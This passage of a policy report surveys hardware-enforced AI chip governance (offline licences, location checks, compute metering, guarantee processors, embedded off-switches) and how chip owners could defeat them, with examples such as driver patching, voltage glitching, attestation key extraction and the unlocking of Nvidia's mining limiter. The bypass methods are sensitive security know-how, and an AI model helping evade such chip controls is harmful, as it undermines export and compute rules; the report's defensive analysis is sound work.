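# Low-level attacks on hardware-enforced AI governance, and the defences against them

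## What hardware-enforced AI rules are, and what they run on

Hardware-enforced AI governance means making AI chips check, and sometimes enforce, rules about their own use. A rule might limit the countries where a chip may run, or how much computing it may do before somebody renews its permission. These chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which do most of the arithmetic behind large AI models. Every proposal that enforces a rule needs an enforcement point, a component that checks the rule and can refuse to run if the check fails. The enforcement point depends on the components around and below it, from the server's operating system down to settings that the factory makes permanent in the silicon. An attacker who compromises one of these may not need to attack the rule itself.

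### Why governments and researchers want it

Governments already regulate AI computing power (compute) but have few ways to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which surveys 20 proposed mechanisms, gives the usual reasons for regulating compute. Outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, a few states can deny access to advanced chips, and a count of operations roughly measures what a model can do.

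The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the restrictions provide no way to track a chip after its first sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip that could prove its location, or that stopped working without a licence, would extend control past the point of sale.

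Domestic rules have a similar weakness. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications, for example) to train. Ansari found that the EU, the UK and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, all relied on developers to report their own figures.

The problem is even harder between rival states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that major powers will hesitate to limit their own AI work without credible assurance that competitors are doing the same, and that inspections thorough enough to provide it could expose security secrets. A device that both sides had audited could carry out the checks and release only the result, such as confirmation that a model was trained with less than an agreed amount of computing.

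Even a perfectly secure chip would not achieve all of this. A cap on training compute doesn't cover the abilities developers can add after training by letting a model compute for longer on each question. Ansari reports that startups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, which weakens any rule that relies on finding large clusters. These problems come from the choice of rule and are separate from whether the rule would survive an attack.

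### The main proposals

An offline licence is a signed, time-limited permission that the owner loads into the chip. The chip checks the licence, and after it expires the chip slows down or stops until a new one arrives. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposed a version in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its computing performance. This is attractive for export control because the regulator can decline to renew a smuggled chip's licence without having to find the chip. Ansari notes a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra features of Intel's processors under licence.

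Location verification measures how quickly a chip answers. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip at most *c* × *t* / 2 away, where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres a second. An answer after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. An evader can add delay to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer than it is. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari draws on, estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the network would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. The measurement locates whatever holds the key, so it reliably locates the chip only if nobody has copied the key out of it.

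Compute metering counts the operations a chip performs and compares the total with an allowance. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use. Kulp and colleagues suggested adding logic that would keep those counts within a licensed maximum. But one chip's count is a poor measure of a whole training run. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second at its peak, so 10,000 of them running at that rate would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about twelve days, when each chip would have counted only 10^21. A meter for training runs therefore has to add up authenticated counts from many chips without counting anything twice.

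The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is the broadest of the designs. Petrie and colleagues propose putting the AI chip, its memory and a second chip, called the guarantee processor, inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt it and sign claims about it. The processor could also block work that broke a rule, if its owner or a group of governments configured it to do so. Opening the enclosure would trigger a separate circuit that erases the secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip. The rules could be updated, and the processor could block the chip unless it received an update about every three months.

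Embedded off-switches spread enforcement across the chip, so an attacker would face many independent switches instead of one. In Petrie's design, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of logic that the chip needs to work. Each block independently checks a signed licence and counts down a usage allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its piece of logic and the chip starts to produce faults. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

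### What exists today and what is still a design

"Hardware-enforced" is a loose name, because many of these rules would be code. A rule in software is an ordinary program on the server's main processor, perhaps part of a driver or a monitoring tool. Both the regulator and the owner can change it quickly. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, is this sort of tool, though it only reports information and doesn't enforce any rules. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

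Firmware is software stored on a device that starts it and controls its hardware. A rule in firmware runs on small controllers inside the device. On a modern GPU, the maker signs the firmware and the chip rejects any version without a valid signature, so the owner cannot simply edit it, but the maker can still fix it on chips already in use. Location checks and offline licences could first be added in firmware, on GPUs that customers have already bought, if the existing controllers have the functions these rules need.

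A rule built into a chip's circuitry can't be changed by an update, which protects the rule but also makes any mistake in it permanent. The off-switch blocks are rules of this kind, and the factory would wire even their public keys into read-only memory. Such rules can't be added to chips already sold. For on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in service.

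The H100 already has several of the parts: keys that Nvidia fuses into it at manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, signed reports on its own state, and the counters. Nobody has publicly shown a working governance meter, FlexHEG or embedded off-switch. Ansari grades all 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: "currently deployable" (production systems or functional prototypes exist), "near-term" (the remaining work is engineering), "requires R&D" (the idea is plausible but lacks a working prototype) and "speculative" (there is no clear route to building it).

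Nine of the 20 can work without any new function on the chip: cloud billing records, classification of cloud workloads, identity checks on cloud customers, power monitoring, chip registries, on-site inspection, refusal of service by cloud providers, export controls, and controls on chipmaking equipment. At least one version of each of the other 11 depends on the chip.

| Mechanism | What the chip would have to do | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
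|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Sign timed challenges | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Remote attestation and licence checks | Prove its identity and software, check a signed licence | Near-term on existing commercial features; requires R&D against strong attackers |
| Compute metering | Count operations and report or cap the total | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation | Run a job in isolation and prove facts about it | Requires R&D |
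| Proof of training | Save fingerprints of a model at intervals during training | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG claims | Route all traffic through a guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Halt essential logic when an allowance runs out | Requires R&D |
| Compute licensing | Refuse large jobs without a licence | Deployable as legal reporting; requires R&D in hardware |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Lose performance when a licence lapses | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
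| Networking limits | Restrict fast links to an approved group of chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on it |
| Multiparty control | Start a training run only with several parties' signatures | Speculative |

Ansari rates some mechanisms as deployable now, and all of them work from outside the chip. No rule on the chip rates higher than near-term, and the two mechanisms with that rating are the ones that rely most on features Nvidia already ships. Ansari based the ratings on published literature and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings measure readiness, so a mechanism with a high rating may still be easy to break.

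### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would write part of this catalogue into law. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that covered chips sent abroad have a mechanism for verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Software, firmware, hardware and physical measures all qualify, as do periodic audits at the buyer's site, so Commerce could comply without putting any rule on a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called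 the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it, as Newsroom America relays. Foster also plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill. The text of that bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026) appeared on 8 December and includes the Chip Security Act, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). The House could vote within the week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new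 China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). As of 9 December 2026, the act was still a proposal, but its prospects were good.

### The layers of an AI server

A typical AI server has one or two ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the operating system, and several GPUs, often eight. A training job passes through several layers of software and hardware before a GPU does any of its arithmetic.

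The top layer is the application, the program that trains or runs the model. It requests memory and submits work through the layers below rather than managing the GPU itself, and it has to rely on their responses being correct.

The kernel comes next. It is the core of the operating system and controls memory and devices for all other programs. The GPU's driver, which turns an application's requests into commands for the chip, runs largely inside the kernel and has the same privileges. On a machine that a company owns, the company's administrators control both the kernel and the driver and can replace either.

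In a cloud data centre, the kernel often runs on top of a hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. The hypervisor assigns GPUs to virtual machines and can influence the time shown by their clocks. It also configures the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. Some processors offer confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the hypervisor should not be able to read it.

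Below that is firmware, which a server has on its motherboard, its network cards, each GPU, and a management controller that lets operators restart the machine remotely. The CPU has its own version, called microcode. These low-level instructions define how some of the processor's other instructions behave, and the manufacturer can update them. The kernel cannot independently check that an instruction did what the manual describes, so a change in microcode can alter how all the software above it behaves.

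The security processor is a small, separate processor inside the chip that starts the chip safely and guards its keys. It relies on fuses, which are bits in the chip that can be written only once. The maker uses them to store keys, limits on which firmware versions the chip may accept, and permanent settings, such as whether debugging is open or closed.

The debug interface is a connection for testing and repair through which an engineer can inspect or change the chip's internal state. It does not fit neatly into the order above because, depending on how much access it gives, it can bypass the operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware together. Makers use it in the factory and usually lock it before sale, but they keep some way of unlocking it because they need it again when a customer returns a faulty part.

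An Nvidia data-centre GPU repeats much of this structure on a smaller scale, with several controllers that each run their own code:

- The FSP is the security processor that starts first on recent generations and checks the firmware that follows.
- The GSP, or GPU System Processor, runs a large body of firmware that has taken over much of the driver's work in setting up and managing the chip.
- SEC2 is a security engine that runs signed code for cryptographic work, including the handling of encrypted commands when the GPU is in its confidential mode.

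A proposal to put a rule "in GPU firmware" is incomplete unless it specifies the controller, because the FSP and the GSP differ in how much code they run, what information about a workload they can access, and how much an attacker gains by taking one over.

### How a chip checks its code and reports on itself

Suppose a maker adds a licence check to a GPU's firmware, and an owner copies the firmware, deletes the check and tries to load the altered copy.

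The first obstacle is the digital signature. The maker has two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone may know. Before releasing the firmware, the maker runs it through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, and uses the private key to compute a signature from that fingerprint. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature matches a fingerprint, but producing a matching signature without the private key is infeasible in practice. Deleting the licence check changes the firmware's fingerprint, so the maker's old signature no longer matches.

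Secure boot makes the GPU perform that test every time it starts. The chip first runs code called the root of trust, which it trusts without checking. This code usually sits in read-only memory, and fuses hold the maker's public key or that key's fingerprint. The root of trust computes the firmware's fingerprint, tests the signature and halts if the test fails, as it would for the owner's altered copy. If the test succeeds, the firmware starts and checks the next piece in the same way, so a chain of checks runs from the fuses up to the licence rule.

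The owner can also load genuine firmware from before the maker added the licence check, since its signature is still valid. To refuse this older firmware, the chip needs a security version number, which rises with each security fix, and a fuse setting that records the lowest number the chip may accept.

All this happens inside the GPU, where a regulator cannot watch it. The regulator can instead use attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded. The regulator's server sends a fresh random number. The GPU returns that number with its identity and the fingerprints of its firmware, all signed with a private key that should exist only in that chip. The server checks the signature against a certificate from the maker and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. It also checks that the random number is the one it just sent,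 so that the owner cannot reuse a report from when the GPU was running approved firmware. A report that passes identifies the firmware the chip loaded, but does not show whether that firmware has an exploitable flaw. Someone who has extracted the chip's key could also produce a passing report without a GPU.

### Control from beneath

Anyone who controls a layer beneath the one that enforces a rule can usually remove the rule or feed it false inputs. This explains a large share of the failures of hardware-enforced rules.

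Removal is the simpler of the two. If the licence check is in the application, the user can delete it. If it is in the driver, an administrator with control of the kernel can patch it out. A check in signed firmware is much safer, because the same administrator would need a lower-level way to remove it, such as a flaw in the boot code, the maker's signing key or an unlocked debug interface.

Deception leaves the check in place but feeds it false information. A licence that expires on a certain date depends on a clock, and if the hypervisor supplies that clock, it can be set so that the expiry date never arrives. A compute meter depends on its counters. Nvidia designed the H100's counters for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari therefore judges repurposed counters the weakest of the metering designs against an adversary, though also the cheapest.

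Most exceptions to the principle come from cryptography. A hypervisor that carries a signed message can delay or discard it but cannot forge one. This favours a licence that needs renewal over a shutdown command, because an owner can escape the command by blocking the network, but blocking a renewal leaves the chip without permission to run. Confidential virtual machines use encryption to remove the hypervisor from the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The processor, its microcode and its security processor remain part of it.

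The fuses depend on the physical chip, which its owner also controls. Kulp and colleagues, quoted by Ansari, concluded that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia built those features for cloud services in which several customers share hardware, but enforcing an export rule or a compute limit requires protection against the machine's owner.

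## Stating the rule and who might try to break it

An assessment needs a claim specific enough that an experiment or inspection could show it to be false. A policy aim such as "smuggled chips should be useless" is too vague to test, because it leaves open how useless the chips must be, how many chips are involved and how capable the smuggler is.

### From a policy aim to a testable claim

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) offers a usable starting point. It requires the off-switches to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, and the main attacker it considers is a private group with hardware expertise and a secret budget of around $1 billion. Unlocking one chip after months of laboratory work would not show that the off-switches fail this requirement, but a program that anyone could copy and use to unlock any chip would.

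An export regulator might claim that, for five years after export, no private group with the chips in its own building and up to $1 billion to spend can run 10,000 of them without a licence, at more than 1% of normal speed, for more than 30 days before the regulator detects it. These numbers are illustrative.

The speed limit determines how much computing remains available without a licence. In RAND's licensing scheme, an unlicensed GPU still runs at 1% of full speed, so 10,000 smuggled GPUs would do the work of 100 at full speed. The regulator also needs a unit for measuring use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) uses clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow running time. Cycle counts suit a rule that turns chips on or off, but a regulator cannot use them to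 tell a forbidden training run from permitted work.

The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on the harm. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that a thief may need to compromise only one device to steal sensitive data such as a model's weights, while somebody evading a licence might have to modify thousands or millions. The same flaw can therefore disprove a claim that weights are protected without disproving a claim that licences are enforced. The claim must also specify which chips it covers. If a chip was sold before the licence check existed, the claim doesn't cover it until the owner installs the new firmware and raises the fuse setting that blocks older versions. The regulator should ask for an attestation that the owner has done both.

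After a regulator refuses a new licence, an owner can keep running a chip until the licences already issued are used up. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which is just under six days at two billion cycles a second. The chip must record which licences it has used, and the safest place for that record is its fuses, where perhaps tens or hundreds of bits are free. For 100 bits to last five years at one bit per licence, each licence would have to run for about 18 days. Owners could also stockpile licences, unless the regulator demands proof that they have used the old ones before it issues more. If the regulator issues three 18-day licences at a time, an owner could run for up to 54 days after a refusal, which would break a 30-day limit.

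The rule must also define what counts as detection, which might include a broken seal, a failed attestation or a chip that stops reporting. Petrie and Aarne warn that a company could tamper with a few devices and report them as "lost", so the regulator has to decide in advance how many missing chips amount to a breach.

A second claim should cover harm the mechanism itself could cause. Petrie's off-switches must not let anyone block legitimate use, copy data out of the chip or alter its computations.

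### Who the adversaries are

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around an on-chip mechanism, including an ordinary company avoiding a regulation. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. In a minimally adversarial context, few users have much reason to attack. Onni Aarne worked on both that report and the later one with Petrie, which describes covert and open adversaries in more detail.

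A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection. Petrie and Aarne count domestically regulated AI companies as covert adversaries. Such a company would probably tell only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and would prefer a firmware flaw that it could later call an accident. They cite the precedent of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees worked on modifications that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. States are also covert adversaries while they remain in a treaty, though they might assign hundreds of specialists to cheating.

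An overt adversary accepts being caught. The usual example is a state that abandons a treaty and puts thousands of experts to work on chips it already holds. A smuggler is in much the same position because the chips are already hidden from inspectors, so the smuggler has no reason to avoid leaving marks on them.

Ansari sorts adversaries by ability instead, into three tiers:

- Commercial actors mostly attack logic. They exploit weak start-up checks or mistakes in how a chip validates a licence, or they rearrange their work so that a monitor misclassifies it.
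- Well-resourced non-state groups can add physical attacks on selected chips. They can buy equipment that infers secrets from a chip's power use or radio emissions, or that disturbs its voltage to make a check go wrong.
- States can use specialised laboratories to open chips, probe them and edit their circuits. They may also be able to plant a backdoor during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

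An assessor needs both schemes because an attacker's ability and fear of detection vary separately. A state bound by a treaty has great ability and a strong reason to hide, while a small smuggling ring may have little of either.

The sources disagree about how far physical attacks by states would scale. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, and so worries more about backdoors. Petrie and Aarne think that a state that found a weakness in the hardware could systematically disable the mechanism on many chips. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on the success rate, the equipment and the time each chip took, and they consider the cost per device hard to estimate. Until somebody measures that cost, the claim should list "physical attacks don't scale" as an assumption. There is less disagreement about software flaws, since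 an attack that works on one chip can usually be copied to all chips running the same version.

### Why the owner is the hard case

A chip's owner has three advantages that an outside hacker lacks. Administrator rights let the owner replace the operating system, the driver and the hypervisor. Physical possession lets the owner open the server, attach instruments and cut the power or the network. The owner also has time, because a disconnected chip can be stored with its current firmware until somebody finds a flaw in that version, and AI tools that search for flaws may shorten the wait. Petrie's 2024 paper notes that owners could exploit one flawed release indefinitely on chips last updated before that release came out.

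Commercial confidential computing protects well against attackers with administrator rights. Its typical customer rents a virtual machine and wants to keep the cloud company's staff and software out of it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's version, besides encrypting memory, is meant to stop the hypervisor from changing that memory unnoticed or faking the signed report of what the machine loaded at the start. AMD assumed a hostile hypervisor that can pause, copy and move the virtual machine and control every device attached to it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes an even stronger attacker for Nvidia's GPU version, who can also tamper with traffic between CPU and GPU, try to install other firmware, or unplug the GPU.

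AMD's design does, however, assume that whoever houses the machine will not attack the hardware. In a cloud, that is normally the same company that runs the hypervisor, so the customer trusts it with the hardware but not with the hypervisor. This is reasonable for a cloud customer, because a provider caught probing its own servers would lose business. But under a licence or a compute cap, the party assumed not to attack the hardware is the one the rule is meant to restrain.

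Both designs therefore do not try to defend against two kinds of attack that matter here. One is denial of service, since nobody can guarantee that a machine keeps running when an attacker controls its power switch. The other is sophisticated physical attack, such as probing memory connections, disturbing the voltage or opening the chip's package. Gu and colleagues add that opening a modern GPU to probe it is difficult and likely to destroy it. That reassures a customer whose secret is in one particular GPU, but an owner with thousands can ruin some while learning how to probe the others.

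Excluding physical attacks already has practical consequences. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to *Attestable Audit* (2026). The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD planned no mitigation because physical attacks were out of scope. Intel maintained its similar position in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). Vendors can still narrow the exclusion slightly. After an earlier attack called BadRAM, which made memory modules misreport their layout, AMD added a check at start-up and now records the check's completion in the attestation report.

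### Which rules the exclusions undermine

Denial of service does little damage to a renewable licence, because an owner who blocks the renewal only loses computing. Blocking messages helps the owner when a rule requires something to happen, such as a monthly usage report, an immediate shutdown on command or a warning that a large training run has begun. The regulator can fix many of these rules by making the next licence depend on the report, so that a chip that stops reporting eventually stops working.

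That repair works only if the GPU itself needs the licence to run. Suppose a regulator puts a compute meter in a confidential virtual machine, but the GPU also works without the meter. The owner can stop that virtual machine and run the GPU from an ordinary one, without breaking the encryption. The meter's records would be accurate but would leave out everything the GPU did after the switch.

The physical exclusion undermines any rule whose evidence is a signature from a key in the owner's building, including location checks, usage reports and proofs about how a model was trained. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attacker who extracts one key from their own machine, then presents work done there as if it came from a trusted organisation's servers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an ordinary attestation report contains no evidence that anyone is physically protecting the machine, so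 the verifier gets no warning.

Rules aimed at cloud customers can mostly still be enforced. If a government limits what foreign customers may train on rented GPUs, the provider can run the checks, and the customers have no access to the building. *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host for the same reason, and *Proof of Cloud* adds a second signature from the data centre to show that the machine is inside it. Both solutions fail when the host is under suspicion, and neither helps with a chip that a smuggler has moved to a private warehouse.

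A licence check falls in between. The chip can verify a licence with a public key, so an owner who takes the chip apart finds nothing that would help forge a licence. But the owner can still try to make the chip skip the check or ignore its result, and how hard that is depends on where the check runs.

### One licence check in four places

In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator signs a small file that names one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip confirms that the signature is valid, that the file names this chip and that the licence number is higher than any it has used. It then records the number, starts work and counts down the cycles. At zero it halts and checks for another licence. The table shows this check placed in four parts of a server. The last column is a judgement based on how each part works, and it assumes that the regulator's signing key is safe,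 since anyone who stole it could issue valid licences for all four.

| Where the check runs | What has to work correctly (the trusted computing base) | Which adversaries could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | The driver, the kernel, any hypervisor, and the administrators who control them | Any owner, by changing the driver |
| GPU control firmware (GSP) | The GSP's firmware, the start-up code and FSP that check it, the version fuses, the record of used licences, the maker's signing key | A commercial owner who finds a software flaw or an old version that the chip still accepts; a non-state group by disturbing a check; a state |
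| Security processor (FSP or SEC2) | Its start-up code and firmware, the fuses, the record of used licences, the maker's signing key, the cycle counter, the connection that halts the GPU | A commercial owner only with a rarer flaw; a non-state group by physical attack on selected chips; a state |
| Thousands of circuit blocks | The block design, the factory, and a layout that sends all useful work through the blocks | A commercial or non-state actor only through a flaw that the blocks share; a state through such a flaw, a factory backdoor or possibly large-scale circuit editing |

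The driver is a poor place for a rule meant to bind the owner. Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver, so an owner could rebuild it without the check and put the official version back before an inspection. A driver check still has some value against customers who rent only part of a machine and don't control the driver.

Moving the check into the GSP stops the owner from simply editing it. The driver hands the GSP's firmware to the GPU at start-up, but the FSP accepts it only if Nvidia has signed it. The weakness is that the GSP has so much contact with software the owner controls. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GSP, and a mistake in handling any of them might let an administrator break in. An attacker could also disturb the chip's voltage during the signature check, which can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware.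 Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on secure start-up.

A security processor runs less code, and Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have formally verified its security logic, meaning it proved mathematically that the code meets a specification. CNAS favours this kind of placement, with a hardened security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware and licence are both current. However, SEC2 accepts commands from ordinary applications as well as from the driver, so it is less isolated than its role suggests. And if a security processor relies on the GSP to halt the GPU, the GSP's firmware is once again part of the trusted computing base.

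Circuit blocks remove firmware and the maker's signing key from the list. Each block creates a fresh random number that its licence must match, so it needs no record of old licences. The main benefit is that an attacker must defeat many blocks without damaging the logic beside them. If an attempt to disturb one block succeeded 99% of the time, and the blocks failed independently, the chance of defeating 1,000 at once would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But a flaw in the licence logic that identical blocks share, or a route through the chip that avoids them, would defeat them all together. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs and auditing the layout.

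Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room in each block for defences against voltage disturbance and against leaking secrets through power use. Leakage matters less in the main design, which stores no secret, though some of the alternative blocks hold secret keys. The doubt about voltage disturbance is harder to dismiss without a working chip to test.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

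With every placement in the table, the regulator eventually has to deal with an owner who has tools, so it has to decide what physical protection should achieve. A tamper-evident enclosure makes it hard to interfere with a chip without leaving marks that an inspector would notice. A tamper-responsive one, like FlexHEG's, reacts to the intrusion. A tamper-proof one is meant to defeat the attack whether or not anyone inspects the chip.

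Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that could resist even highly motivated states. They think automatic enforcement matters most against those whom punishment does not deter, such as terrorists who are indifferent to it and powerful states that can withstand it. An inspector's report would not stop either group, or a smuggler whose warehouse no inspector visits.

Ansari argues for tamper evidence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material. Under this standard, protection has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and has to leave evidence when a state attacks its own chips. This is easier to achieve because tamper-evident enclosures probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and data centres usually have cameras already. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that attackers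 have apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could do so unnoticed across a large share of a data centre.

There is little evidence that tamper-proofing works, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes its record of practical success as limited. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but researchers had broken an older IBM model, and Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best enclosures. AI chips are also hard to enclose. Each gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and its fast connections to other chips have to pass through the enclosure. Repairs are also frequent. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware.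 If nobody may open the enclosure, some hardware that could have been repaired has to be replaced, and enclosures that destroy the chip after a false alarm add to the replacements.

Inspection also has limits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) questions how thorough on-site visits can be, and the IAEA model depends on states agreeing to admit inspectors. CNAS treats the two standards as stages. Chips would be tamper-evident where occasional inspections are possible, and later generations would be tamper-proof to reduce the need for inspections.

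Petrie and Aarne offer a better way to choose, which is to ask whether the rule concerns the past or the future. If two states want to confirm what their chips have already done, tamper evidence is sufficient, because each side can stop believing the other's reports once it finds a broken seal. If a rule must control what a chip will do after its owner stops cooperating, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the attacker can remove the rule. An export licence is the second kind of rule whenever the chip may end up with a smuggler. A regulator who can afford only tamper evidence should therefore limit the claim to chips at known addresses that inspectors can visit.

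## How earlier restrictions on graphics chips held up

Nobody has publicly tested a licence check on a data-centre GPU against an owner who wanted to remove it. The nearest evidence comes from buyers' attempts to undo limits that Nvidia put on its own graphics chips for commercial reasons. Those buyers owned the chips and faced no inspections, so they resemble smugglers more than companies that have to hide their cheating.

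### The mining limiter, 2021 to 2022

Miners earn cryptocurrency by repeating a calculation called hashing as fast as they can. In 2021 graphics cards were good at mining Ethereum, and miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any. When Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 on 25 February 2021, it included a limiter that cut the card's mining efficiency by around 50%, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. Games still ran at full speed, so the limiter had to detect mining and slow only that.

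Nvidia told reporters that the GeForce RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining was "not just a driver thing". Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* explained that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware had to complete a secure handshake. The limit failed in less than three weeks because Nvidia mistakenly released a driver for developers without the complete throttling code. Microsoft distributed this driver to people testing Windows. Notebookcheck reported that it raised the card's mining speed from 25 million hashes a second to between 45 and 50 million. Nvidia admitted the error and withdrew the driver, but copies were still available to download.

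TechPowerUp (2021) concluded that the limiter had been purely in the driver. The handshake may still have existed, because it could confirm only that a driver was genuine, and this one was. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* took the episode as proof that such systems are only as strong as their weakest link. A licence check on an AI chip would have the same weakness if the maker ever released genuine software without the check, even a version meant for internal testing.

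Withdrawing the driver did not fix the cards already sold, and TechPowerUp expected miners to keep the faulty driver and ignore every later update. Nvidia revised the limiter for future cards, and from May 2021 most new RTX 30 cards had the revised version, under the name Lite Hash Rate.

The revised limiter lasted longer. NiceHash, a mining software company, restored 70% of full mining performance in August 2021 (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*). It announced a full unlock on 7 May 2022 (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022), and several outlets confirmed that it worked. The full unlock did not cover the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter, but NiceHash soon restored 90% of their mining performance (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock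 for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*). That release required a fairly recent Nvidia driver, so owners did not have to give up updates to use it.

These breaks needed only software, and miners needed no special skill because NiceHash's program applied the unlock automatically. NiceHash did not publish its method, presumably to make a fix harder, as Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggested. TechPowerUp reported that a group called LAPSUS$ stole about a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including source code for drivers and firmware, and threatened to release a bypass for the limiter. An assessor should therefore not rely on a chip maker's code staying secret.

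The limiter may still have been worthwhile for Nvidia. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, its stated aim was to get more cards to gamers at better prices, and for about a year a limited card was a worse purchase for a miner. Ethereum then abandoned mining in September 2022, which removed most of the reason to attack the limiter, but a regulator controlling AI chips can't expect demand to disappear in the same way.

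### The CMP 170HX

Nvidia also sold cards made for miners. One of these, the CMP 170HX, came out in 2021 at about $5,000. It contains the GA100, the same chip as the A100, which was then Nvidia's best data-centre GPU. Nvidia kept the fast memory connection that Ethereum mining needs and restricted almost everything else. This makes the card the closest of the three cases to an AI chip under a compute limit.

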